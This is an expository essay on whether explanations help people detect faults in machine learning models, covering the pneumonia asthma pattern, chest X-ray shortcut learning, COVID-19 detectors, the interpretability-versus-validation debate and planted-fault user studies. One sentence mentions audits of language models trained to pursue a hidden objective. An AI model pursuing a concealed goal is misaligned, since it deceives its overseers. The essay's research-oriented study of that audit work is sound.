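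This gap may matter less than it seems for the choice between models. On a typical post, both models would have been correct, and the original model was right more often, so workers who saw only posts and predictions would have had little reason to prefer the cleaned model. The gap matters more for the word removal. A developer could have given workers a list of the words that differ most in frequency between the two newsgroups, with no model or explanation. "Keith" and "Posting" would have been near the top, and workers might have deleted them just as quickly.

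Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, included a group that saw no explanations. Participants had experience with machine learning and compared two image models meant to detect trains and buses. One model was trained on correct labels, and the other on data in which cars, vans and trucks were labelled as trains and buses, so it actually detected cars. Participants studied 32 example pictures with both models' predictions and confidence. They then chose which model a company should deploy at a station, depending on which errors it most wanted to avoid, and which model was more likely to be right about each of 12 new pictures.

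Some participants saw heatmaps from SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM, two common methods. Others saw an "oracle" heatmap, which the researchers designed using simple rules to point to the right answer. Each kind appeared either with the examples only or with both the examples and the questions.

| Explanation | With the examples only | With examples and questions |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 80.0% | 48.9% |
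| Grad-CAM | 68.6% | 66.7% |
| Oracle | 72.2% | 75.6% |

The group without explanations answered 67.8% correctly, and no other group differed significantly from it after the researchers corrected for six comparisons. The group that saw SmoothGrad maps throughout differed most, answering 48.9% correctly. The oracle helped people describe the models. About 42% of those who saw it mentioned the false alarms on cars, compared with 17% of those without explanations, but their choices were not significantly better.

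The study was too small to rule out a useful effect. The reported percentages fit a group size of six people, and the margins of error were around 10 percentage points for each group. The example pictures also showed the car detector making mistakes, so participants could learn a lot from the predictions alone. In the newsgroup data, the worse model looked better on held-out predictions, so an explanation had more to add. A fair test of explanations in that situation would need a group that sees no explanations and two models whose faults do not show in the examples.

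People may also choose the model whose explanations look more sensible, which is not always the better one. In *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (2021), participants chose between text models after seeing explanations from one of two attribution methods. They picked the better model with either method when it was far better, but when the gap was smaller, though still about 20 points on a standard measure of accuracy, the results clearly depended on the method. The study does not establish whether one method is more faithful to the models' reasoning, so the method that leads people to the right model does not necessarily describe the models more accurately.

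These experiments all use faults the researchers knew about, and they generally show people cases where the fault is visible. Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, show why this could make explanations look more useful than they are. They deleted every negative film review containing the word "movie" from a training set, so a model learned to treat "movie" as a sign of praise. Its accuracy on test reviews with the word fell to 47.5%, about the level of guessing. But fewer than 3.3% of reviews contained the word, so someone who looked at six random explanations would have had at most an 18% chance of seeing the fault.

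### Scoring both models on data from a new source

Ribeiro's team knew which newsgroup model was better because they had scored both on web pages. A developer could do the same and skip the explanations. If the two models' errors are independent, about 90 labelled pages would be enough for the cleaned model to score higher 95% of the time. Labelling 90 pages takes longer than looking at six posts with explanations, but it does not depend on anyone recognising a word the model should not rely on. It also gives an estimate of how well each model works, which here would have shown that neither was very good.

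Testing a model on new data shows only how it handles the differences in that data. In the language tasks that D'Amour and colleagues studied, models that did well on one stress test often did no better than the rest on a different one, so the best model at one new hospital may not be the best at another. Average accuracy can also hide a rare fault. If Idahl's model were right about 90% of other reviews, its mistakes on reviews with "movie" would lower its overall accuracy by only about 1.4 points. A developer would have to score those reviews separately to find the fault, and an explanation that listed "movie" as a reason for praise could prompt that check.

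Sometimes a developer cannot get suitable data in time. A lender may have to wait years to learn whether borrowers repay, and a hospital about to install a new type of scanner has no images from it. For rare diseases or frauds, even a large new sample may contain too few positive cases to show which of two models is better. In these cases an explanation may be the only evidence of how the models differ, and the developer has to judge which features will still be predictive.

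Developers may also be unable to measure the outcome they care about until the model is in use. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a website that recommends articles and wants to keep its readers. Its developers can measure how well a model predicts clicks, but not whether readers will still visit in six months. They might therefore choose a less accurate model because it relies less on features typical of clickbait. This choice assumes that clickbait drives readers away, which the website can check only by trying both models on real readers.

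## Faults found in medical models

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers planted a fault or already knew of one before testing whether people could see it. Medical researchers have also found faults that nobody planted, in models meant for real patients or in close copies of such models. They found some through a readable model, some through an explanation and some by testing on data from elsewhere.

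### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large research project compared machine learning methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home, which is cheaper and safer for people who don't need a hospital. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one data set compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The project's researchers still decided the neural networks were too risky to use.

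The reason came from a less accurate method that produces readable rules. One rule said that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of death. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the rule matched the records because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. *Transparent ML* (Caruana, 2017) adds that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner.

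The records show how often patients died under the care they received, while the hospital needed to know how often they would die at home. If $x$ stands for a patient's features and $a$ for the treatment, the death rate in the records is

$$P(\text{death} \mid x) = \sum_{a} P(\text{death} \mid x, a)\,P(a \mid x)$$

Suppose that 20% of asthmatic patients would die if sent home and 5% if treated in intensive care, and that 95% of them go to intensive care and the rest go home. Their recorded death rate is then 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 20%, or 5.75%. About 11% of all patients in the study's records died, so asthma seems to halve the risk. If a hospital sends asthmatic patients home because of this prediction, their risk rises to 20%.

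The asthma pattern is not data leakage, because a history of asthma is known when the patient arrives. Testing on held-out data cannot expose the problem, because the same hospitals treated those patients in the same way. Caruana (2022) points out in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that a model even scores better on the test set if it learns the pattern. He adds that the same model would suit a health insurer, which presumably wants to predict what happens under usual care.

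The researchers never saw the asthma pattern in the neural networks, but they assumed the networks had learned it too, since the networks were more accurate than the rules. They knew several ways to remove it, such as retraining without the asthma feature. They worried that the networks might have learned similar patterns that nobody knew about. For example, if pregnant women also received more aggressive treatment, a network might recommend sending them home. The researchers chose logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single negative weight that they could see and change.

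### Effects drawn as curves

Caruana's team later returned to one of the project's data sets, which describes 14,199 patients by 46 features. They used a generalized additive model, which gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results. If $p$ is the probability of death, the model is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_{j} f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here $\beta_0$ sets the baseline risk and $f_j$ is the curve for feature $j$. Each curve can take almost any shape, whereas in logistic regression it is a straight line. The last sum covers selected pairs of features, and a reader can see each pair's joint effect as a coloured map. The team calls the version with pairs GA2M. The training program fits the single curves first, then searches for pairs that account for the remaining errors. In the pneumonia model, it kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs.

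A doctor can read the effect of age directly from its curve. It stays at about −0.27 up to age 50, crosses zero at around 70 and reaches 0.35 at 86. For a patient with a baseline risk of 10% and no other effects, the risk would be about 8% at age 40 and 14% at age 86. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least 1 on the same scale, which would raise a 10% risk to 23% or more.

The team compared the additive models with other methods on these data and on the much larger task of predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days.

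| Method | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs (GA2M) | 0.858 | 0.783 |

GA2M did as well as the best of the less readable methods on both tasks, but the comparison left out neural networks. In the 1990s, neural networks beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same pneumonia data, so a network might have equalled GA2M or done slightly better.

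The asthma pattern appeared again, and the curves also showed a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause: these patients receive care earlier and more aggressively. The rule-based method had not produced a rule about chest pain, so nobody in the 1990s had noticed that pattern. In AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a summary of a 2017 talk, the speaker says that the old neural network had probably learned it too. If so, the researchers were right to worry about what else the network had learned. The episode also shows that a reader of an interpretable model can find only the patterns that particular model has learned.

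Some curves showed problems with the data. The heart rate curve was oddly flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute, and the team found that no patient had a recorded rate in that range. The hospitals had entered zero for the 91% of heart rates that they considered normal or had not measured.

Finding the asthma pattern is easier than correcting it. A doctor can set the model's asthma curve to zero, but that treats asthmatic patients as if their asthma made no difference. The doctor can also redraw the curve to show a higher risk, but the records give little basis for estimating how much higher, because so few of these patients went without intensive care. Part of the pattern may also remain in the terms for correlated features, such as chronic lung disease. The model for returning patients had more than 4,000 terms, too many to read in full, so the team showed only the six that added most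 to the predicted risk for each of three patients.

### X-ray models that recognised the hospital

X-rays have no named features whose curves in a model can be inspected. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested whether neural networks trained on chest X-rays from some hospitals would work at others. They used 158,323 images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. For the pneumonia models, they used the Indiana images only for external testing.

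| Training data | AUC on held-out images from the same source | AUC on Indiana images |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| NIH and Mount Sinai | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The combined model had an AUC of 0.931 on the mixed test set, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. The labels marked pneumonia in 34.2% of Mount Sinai images and only 1.2% of NIH images. Because of this difference, a rule that ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, using only the hospital, has an AUC of 0.861 on the mixed test set. A model can therefore score much higher on the mixed set by recognising the hospital, but this does not help it rank images from the same hospital.

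Zech and colleagues confirmed this by varying the gap in pneumonia rates between the two institutions. They drew sets of 20,000 patients, half from each institution, with pneumonia in 5% overall. When both halves had the same rate, the model scored 0.739 on held-out images and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When 9.9% of the Mount Sinai patients and 0.1% of the NIH patients had pneumonia, the held-out score rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641. This is strong evidence that the model used the hospital as a clue, because little changed between the sets except how well the hospital predicted pneumonia.

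The outside test was less precise than the table suggests, because Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia. The drops for the two models trained at a single institution could have been due to chance. The combined model's held-out score was far too optimistic, but the model still had the highest score of the three in Indiana, so a hospital there might have done well to choose it.

To see how a network could recognise a hospital, the team trained one to do only that. It identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. The image features in KDD Cup 2008 had revealed a patient's group in a similar way. Heatmaps for NIH images highlighted the corners, including a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left and right. Removing the token would not have solved the problem, because when the team divided each image into 49 regions, on average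 about 36 were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty.

Another network distinguished images from Mount Sinai's emergency department and its inpatient wards without error. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with black and white reversed and with distinctive text. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand. The scores showed that the pneumonia model relied on which hospital an image came from. The heatmaps, which explained a different network, suggested how it might do so.

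### COVID-19 models and marks on the image

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many research groups reported models that detected the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020; journal version 2021) gives a reason to doubt these models even before testing them. Many of the groups had taken all their COVID-19 images from one source and all their healthy or other images from another, so any difference between the sources separated the two classes perfectly.

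Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that the team had to rebuild a model of this kind instead of testing the originals, because researchers had published instructions for making their models but not the models themselves. The team trained it on 408 COVID-19 images, mostly copied from scientific publications, and 112,120 images from the NIH. The outside data came from hospitals around Valencia in Spain.

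The models did very well on held-out images but lost half of their predictive performance on the Spanish ones. The team measured performance by AUC, where 0.5 is chance, so the models presumably lost half of their margin above chance. Models trained on the Spanish data also did much worse on the other set, even though the Spanish COVID-19 and comparison images came from the same region. The team checked other possible reasons for the drop. Simpler models did no better, and the gap remained when the team counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it.

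To find out what the models relied on, DeGrave and colleagues used heatmaps from a method called Expected Gradients. The method compares an image $x$ with other images $x'$, here ones without COVID-19. The score of pixel $i$ is

$$\phi_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x',\,\alpha}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

where $\alpha$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that sets how far to blend $x'$ into $x$. The derivative measures how strongly the model's output responds to a small change in the pixel at that point. Multiplying by the difference between the two images and averaging over many blends gives the pixel's share of the difference in output.

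The heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they often highlighted the markers for left and right, arrows added for publication, the edges of the picture or the diaphragm. The team also trained pairs of networks. One network in each pair altered X-rays to look as if they came from the opposite class, and the other learned to detect the alterations. The altering networks changed the cloudiness of the lungs, a real sign of COVID-19, but they also frequently changed the markers and borders.

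Neither result proves that the markers affected the model's output, so the team tested this by editing images. They swapped the markers between one COVID-19 image and one negative image. The model's odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive image and rose about a millionfold for the negative one. Swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size almost never had as large an effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the picture, where they usually appeared in the COVID-19 images, also raised the odds sharply.

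The way the data had been collected raised the suspicion, the outside test showed that it was justified, and the explanations identified particular features that the team could then check. The team needed many images to identify these features. In an account by the Allen School (2021), the University of Washington department where the team worked, Janizek says that a model might appear to behave well on a handful of X-rays. DeGrave thought hospitals probably rarely or never used such models to treat patients, although several had installed at least one of them, COVID-Net.

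### Rudin's argument for readable models

The asthma case fits Rudin's argument for interpretable models in high-stakes decisions. Rudin reasons that if an explanation matched an opaque model in every case, it could replace the model. A useful simplification must therefore be wrong in some cases, and if it is wrong in a tenth of them, the user doesn't know which ones.

An explanation can match a model's outputs but use the wrong features. Suppose a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal record, both of which correlate with race in the data. A simple model that uses race might reproduce many of its predictions, but it would be false to tell a defendant that race was the reason. Heatmaps leave out other information. In Rudin's example, which uses a picture of a husky, the heatmap supporting "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the one supporting "transverse flute".

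The usual defence of opaque models is that they are more accurate. Rudin calls this a myth for data in tables with meaningful features. COMPAS, the commercial system for rating defendants, uses more than 130 factors and keeps its formula secret. On data from Broward County in Florida, a list of three rules did about equally well. It predicts rearrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. A program found these rules by minimising

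$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[f(x_i) \neq y_i\big] + \lambda \cdot \text{size}(f)$$

where $\text{size}(f)$ is the number of rules. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the program adds a rule only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. Short models also leave less room for clerical mistakes. If each of 130 entries has a 1% chance of a typing error, 73% of forms will contain at least one.

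Readability can improve accuracy. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the performance of different methods varied by at most 1% on the same data. Reading the results helped the team find mistakes in the data and false assumptions about how the data were generated. Correcting these improved the predictions much more than changing the method did.

Rudin proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy an opaque model if an equally accurate interpretable one exists. A weaker version would only require companies to report how well interpretable methods perform. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) gives a stricter version, which requires anyone deploying an opaque model to prove first that no interpretable model is similarly accurate. This would probably rule out most opaque models in high-stakes use, partly because it would be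 so hard to prove.

Developers have to measure how much accuracy a readable model loses on each task. Caruana's results support Rudin's view for hospital records, but images are harder. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), an article in *Science*, notes that people generally consider opaque models better for images and other data with very many inputs. A curve for each pixel would be useless, since the same pixel may show a rib in one X-ray and a marker in the next. Rudin replies that developers can build some interpretability into image models without losing accuracy, for example by making them reason from similar past cases. Using a simple type of model is not enough by itself. One of DeGrave's simpler models was a logistic regression, but its inputs were 1,024 features computed by a neural network, and it failed on outside data as the others did.

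The COVID-19 study also weakens the objection that explanations are unfaithful, at least when the goal is to find faults. The heatmaps were needed only to choose what to test, and the edited images then showed whether the heatmaps were right. Rudin seems to accept this use, writing that even an explained model would have drawn attention to the word "portable" on the X-rays in Zech's study. The objection is stronger when a doctor or defendant has to accept an explanation without further testing.

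### The argument for validation

Other researchers think that medicine should demand evidence that a model works, but not an understanding of how. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, disputes the claim that a system must justify its recommendations by causal knowledge and the principles of its field, because medicine itself often lacks such knowledge. For example, doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, describes this as an argument from consistency, which holds that people should judge models by the same standards of evidence as other medical interventions.

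In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Maya Krishnan argues that the concept of interpretability is unclear and that people want it mainly to achieve other goals, such as avoiding errors or discrimination. They can often pursue those goals more directly, for example by checking a model's results for different groups.

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that existing methods fail to produce explanations that help doctors decide about individual patients. In the absence of suitable methods, they recommend thorough validation on internal and external data and warn against making explanations a condition of clinical use. DeGrave's team concluded the opposite from their X-ray study, calling explainable AI a prerequisite for deployment. The two groups disagree partly because DeGrave's team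 used explanations for a different purpose, to audit a model before anyone relied on it.

The X-ray studies give considerable support to validation. Scores on data from other hospitals were enough to reveal faults in both the pneumonia model and the COVID-19 models, even without heatmaps. Those scores would also have been enough for a hospital that only had to decide whether to buy one of these models. The explanations were more useful to developers, who needed to know what to change.

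However, a model can do well on data from new hospitals by relying on clues other than signs of disease. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals as well as at familiar ones. If COVID-19 is more common among men at both, a model that recognises men will keep some of its accuracy. The team concluded that signs of disease accounted for only a minority of their models' performance, since half of it disappeared on outside data and some of the rest probably came from clues like these, though they did not measure how much.

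Zech and colleagues describe a similar risk with collapsed lungs, which doctors treat by inserting a chest tube. A model may learn to detect the tube. It would then score well at every hospital that treats the condition this way, but could miss emergency department patients who do not yet have one.

The asthma pattern is even harder to detect with data from other hospitals. In the example with invented figures, any hospital that sent 95% of its asthmatic patients to intensive care would also record a death rate of 5.75%, so the model's prediction would look correct. A hospital that sent only half would record 12.5%, which might prompt someone to investigate. Adding hospitals helps only if some treat these patients differently.

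London's comparison with aspirin therefore sets a higher standard than a test on old records. Doctors learn whether a drug works by giving it to patients, and the equivalent for the pneumonia model would be a trial in which doctors used its predictions to decide who went home. Such a trial could reveal the harm, but only after asthmatic patients had gone without intensive care. If the trial included few asthmatic patients, the average result might still look good.

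Developers can also check an opaque model for this fault by comparing its average prediction for asthmatic patients with its average for everyone else. This takes only a few lines of code, but someone has to think of asthma first. The additive model displays the effect of every feature, including those nobody thought to question. However, developers might well accept a curve that slopes in the expected direction but is far too steep or too shallow, and then only a trial would show the error.

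### Recent chest X-ray research

Researchers have since developed ways to look for shortcuts in the images before a diagnostic model is trained. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes networks, called "detectives", that each respond to one property of an image, such as sharpness or contrast. If a detective can separate COVID-19 images from the others, a diagnostic model could use the same property as a shortcut. The detectives found shortcuts in both sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections assembled by medical professionals. Sharpness and contrast affect the whole image, so a heatmap might not have revealed these shortcuts. The method can only detect shortcuts in properties for which someone has built a detective.

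*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) reports that shortcuts are not limited to COVID-19 or to particular kinds of network, and that collecting more data does not necessarily remove them. It presents a free program, AutoQC, that checks and standardises large collections of X-rays and picks out images for people to review. The program would have been useful to Zech's team, who found the reversed images only by looking through them.

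Researchers still sometimes test a model on outside data without checking whether it relies on shortcuts. *Externally Validated Deep Learning Analysis of Chest Radiographs* (2026) describes a model that distinguishes COVID-19 from other viral pneumonia. The researchers took several precautions against leakage and tested the model on images from an independent hospital. When it diagnosed other viral pneumonia there, it was right 85.6% of the time, although the hospital supplied only 59 cases of other viral pneumonia. But the researchers did not hide the markers, borders or areas outside the lungs to see whether the predictions changed, and they did not produce heatmaps. They acknowledge that without such checks they cannot fully rule out that the model relies on something other than the disease.

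## Tests of whether explanations reveal faults nobody suspected

DeGrave and colleagues had reason to distrust the COVID-19 models before they made any heatmaps, so they only needed the heatmaps to follow up a suspicion. A developer who suspects nothing needs more from an explanation, because it must reveal a fault that nobody has thought of. Repairing the fault is a separate task, and a method that is good at confirming suspicions may be no help in discovering faults or repairing them.

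### Why researchers plant faults

Researchers have little to check an explanation of an ordinary model against, since nobody knows for certain what the model relies on. Instead, they often delete the features that the explanation ranks highest and see how far the model's score falls. He, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness*, give an example where this test fails. Their model had rated a piece of code as 100% likely to contain a security flaw. When they deleted the 20% of words that a method called Saliency ranked highest, the score fell to 27.7%. When they deleted 20% of the words at random, it fell further, to 11.9%, so by this test choosing words at random would be the better explanation.

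To test whether explanations reveal unsuspected faults, researchers alter the training data so that some feature gives away the answer, train a model on the data, and confirm that it relies on that feature. They need to confirm this because a model may ignore the planted feature, in which case an explanation that leaves it out is correct. Then they check whether an explanation reveals the fault, or whether a person looking at the explanation notices it. Researchers have also tested audits of language models this way, by training a model to pursue a hidden objective before the auditors examine it.

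The husky and wolf experiment was an early test of this kind, but snow is easy to notice and the students knew they were judging whether to trust the model. Later experiments used less obvious signals and more explanation methods, and included models without faults for comparison.

### Birds in the sky and dogs in bamboo

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained a neural network to distinguish birds placed on sky backgrounds from dogs placed on a bamboo forest. To confirm that it had learned the backgrounds, they tested it on pictures of sky and bamboo without animals. It labelled 97% of these as the animal paired with that background in training.

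They then ran 15 attribution methods on the network and compared each heatmap with an ideal one that gave all the importance to the background and none to the animal. They used a standard measure of visual similarity, on which identical images score 1. Thirteen methods, including LIME, scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.1. All 15 scored at least 0.78 against a more lenient ideal, which weighted the background by the heatmap that the method produced for the background alone. A random heatmap would have scored almost zero, so most of the methods marked the planted fault.

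People made less use of the heatmaps than these scores suggest. The team asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells models for recognising dog breeds. The participants saw pictures, the model's predictions and heatmaps from one of three methods, then rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for sale.

| Heatmap | Sound model | Model that relies on the background |
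|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 | 2 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 | 3 |

With two of the methods, the median participant leaned against the faulty model, and with the third, the median rating was the same for the faulty and sound models. Most participants said the faulty model's heatmaps did not highlight the part of the picture they expected, yet some recommended the model anyway.

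Participants were much firmer in rejecting models with other faults, such as one trained on wrongly labelled pictures or one whose last layer the researchers had reset to random values. They did so mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong, and seldom because of the heatmaps. A model that relies on a spurious signal may make few wrong predictions for anyone to notice. Adebayo and colleagues caution that people may have relied on the predictions because they could recognise the breeds themselves. Someone who knew nothing about the subject would have to depend more on the heatmap, but would also have less idea what it should highlight.

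Attributions were also poor at revealing wrong labels in the training data. The team flipped 10% of the labels in the bird and dog data, then compared heatmaps for the affected pictures with those from a model trained on the correct labels. The heatmaps were closely alike, with similarity scores from 0.73 to 0.99.

### Measuring known signals, unknown signals and false alarms

In the first study, every picture contained the planted background, but a developer who doesn't know about a fault may never look at a picture that shows it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, describe an engineer who has to check a model that detects knee arthritis in X-rays, without knowing that the model relies on a hospital's tag. They trained models on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and planted one of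 three signals in a single class: a small text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

To confirm that a model relied on the signal, they defined a spurious score. If $c$ is the signal and $j$ is the class that carries it in the training data, the score is

$$\text{SC}_{c,j}(f) = P\big(f(x \oplus c) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big)$$

where $x \oplus c$ is the picture $x$ with the signal added. In the hand X-rays, for example, the team had put the tag on the pre-puberty class, one of five age groups. If pasting the tag onto 1,000 X-rays that the model places in the other groups moves 900 of them into the pre-puberty group, the score is 0.9. The researchers called a model spurious if it scored above 0.85 for one of the signals and normal if it scored below 0.1 for all of them.

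They compared heatmaps in three ways. The measure for known signals uses pictures that contain the signal and compares the faulty model's heatmap with an ideal one that marks only the signal. The measure for unknown signals uses pictures without the signal and compares the faulty model's heatmaps with the sound model's. If they look alike, nothing in the faulty model's heatmaps would alert the engineer. The false-alarm measure uses pictures with the signal and checks whether the sound model's heatmaps also look as if that model relied on the signal.

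The table shows how closely each model's heatmaps resembled an ideal heatmap that marks only the tag. A useful method would score high for the faulty model and low for the sound one.

| Method | Hand X-rays, faulty model | Hand X-rays, sound model | Dogs, faulty model | Dogs, sound model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
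| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

All four methods highlighted the tag when the faulty model relied on it. They also highlighted it for the sound model, which did not rely on it, and in the dog pictures they did so almost as strongly. An engineer who saw a highlighted tag could not tell from the heatmap whether the model was faulty. All the methods performed poorly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

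In the test for unknown signals, which used hand X-rays without the tag, the two models' heatmaps resembled each other only weakly for three of the methods, with similarity scores of 0.35 to 0.39. But an engineer usually has only one of the two models and so cannot compare them, and a heatmap cannot highlight a tag that isn't in the picture. Guided Backprop, which was best at marking a known tag, gave the most similar heatmaps, at 0.75.

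Adebayo and colleagues also tested TCAV, a method that measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user chooses. The user supplies examples with and without the concept, such as a tag, and a simple classifier finds the direction $v$ that separates them in the network's internal values. If $a$ stands for those values and $h$ for the rest of the network, the model's sensitivity to the concept is

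$$S = \nabla_a h(a) \cdot v$$

TCAV detected reliance on the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, with fewer false alarms than the heatmaps, but it did not detect the blur. When they left the planted signal out of the list of concepts, the scores for the remaining concepts did not differ significantly between the faulty and the sound model, so TCAV can detect reliance on a signal only if someone has thought to test for it.

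### What 200 people recommended

The 2022 study also had 200 participants rate models for recognising dog breeds. About half had trained a machine learning model. The researchers warned a randomly chosen group that the model might rely on spurious signals and did not warn the others. Participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV scores, the training pictures that most influenced a prediction, or the predictions alone. The table gives their median recommendation on the same scale from 1 to 5.

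| Explanation | Not told, sound model | Not told, faulty model | Told, sound model | Told, faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

None of the explanations led participants who had not been told about the fault to conclusively reject the faulty model, but each lowered its median rating from 4 to 3. SmoothGrad and TCAV did not lower the rating of the sound model, whereas the training pictures made people equally doubtful of both models. A rating of 3 might lead a careful company to investigate further, but it would not stop a company in a hurry from deploying the model.

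Even among participants who had been told about possible signals, only those who used TCAV rejected the faulty model. Those who were warned but given no model explanations gave the faulty model a higher median rating than the sound one.

### Data scientists and a table with six problems

Heatmaps may be unusually hard to read, and most data scientists don't work with dog breeds. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested explanations using 1994 census data and models that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They first interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work, then built six of these problems into the task. Eleven other data scientists each received the data, a trained model and an explanation tool. Six used a generalized additive model, the type in which Caruana's team found the asthma pattern, and five used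 SHAP.

| Problem | Data scientists who identified it |
|---|---|
| The age of 10% of high earners replaced with the average, 38 | 4 of 11 |
| A model from 1994 may not suit current data | 10 of 11 |
| Three names for the same kind of federal employer | 1 of 11 |
| Education recorded in two features | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours grouped into arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 |
| Improvements hard to find from 20 misclassified cases | 8 of 11 |

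The false ages matter most here because they are a form of data leakage. Someone had apparently filled in missing ages for high earners only, so an age of 38 partly revealed a person's income. Both models had a test accuracy of about 90%, and their predicted incomes jumped at exactly 38. Seven of the 11 participants missed the problem even though the researchers asked each of them how age related to income, which directed their attention to the right plot. Fewer would probably have found it without that question.

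The study had no group without explanation tools, so it can't show whether the tools helped. A simple count of high earners at each age should also have revealed the spike. But the study does show that experienced people can look at a readable explanation of a fault and fail to recognise the fault. Nearly everyone noticed that a model from 1994 might be out of date, but they didn't need an explanation to see that.

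Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. Few could accurately describe what the tools' plots showed, and many trusted the tools partly because they were publicly available. Participants leaned towards deploying a model even after noticing something suspicious about it, and even when the researchers showed them manipulated explanations that made no sense. The more experienced participants leaned less towards deployment when shown the manipulated explanations.

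### The horse and the source tag

The best-known case of an explanation revealing an unsuspected fault comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019). Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up unrelated cues. The researchers compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network and the other an older kind of model based on Fisher vectors, and both recognised horses very accurately.

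The researchers explained the predictions with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). This method starts with the model's output and divides it among the parts of the model that produced it, one layer at a time, until every pixel has a share. In a neural network, if neuron $i$ contributes $z_{ij}$ to neuron $j$ in the next layer, its share is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

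For example, if a neuron with a share of 6 received contributions of 2 and 1 from two pixels, the pixels get shares of 4 and 2. The pixels' shares add up to the output.

The heatmap for the neural network highlighted the horse and its rider, while the one for the older Fisher vector model highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a tag naming the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures in this widely used collection had such a tag, which people had overlooked. To test the tag's effect, the researchers cut it out of horse pictures, which greatly weakened the Fisher vector model's prediction and hardly changed the network's. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector model's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

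Someone still had to look at the right heatmaps, so the team developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) to search a whole data set. It makes a heatmap for every picture of a class, compares each pair of heatmaps, and groups similar ones. A person then judges whether each group represents a sensible way of recognising the class. For the horse pictures and the older model, SpRAy produced four groups: horses with riders, tags in upright pictures, tags in wide pictures, and hurdles or other riding equipment.

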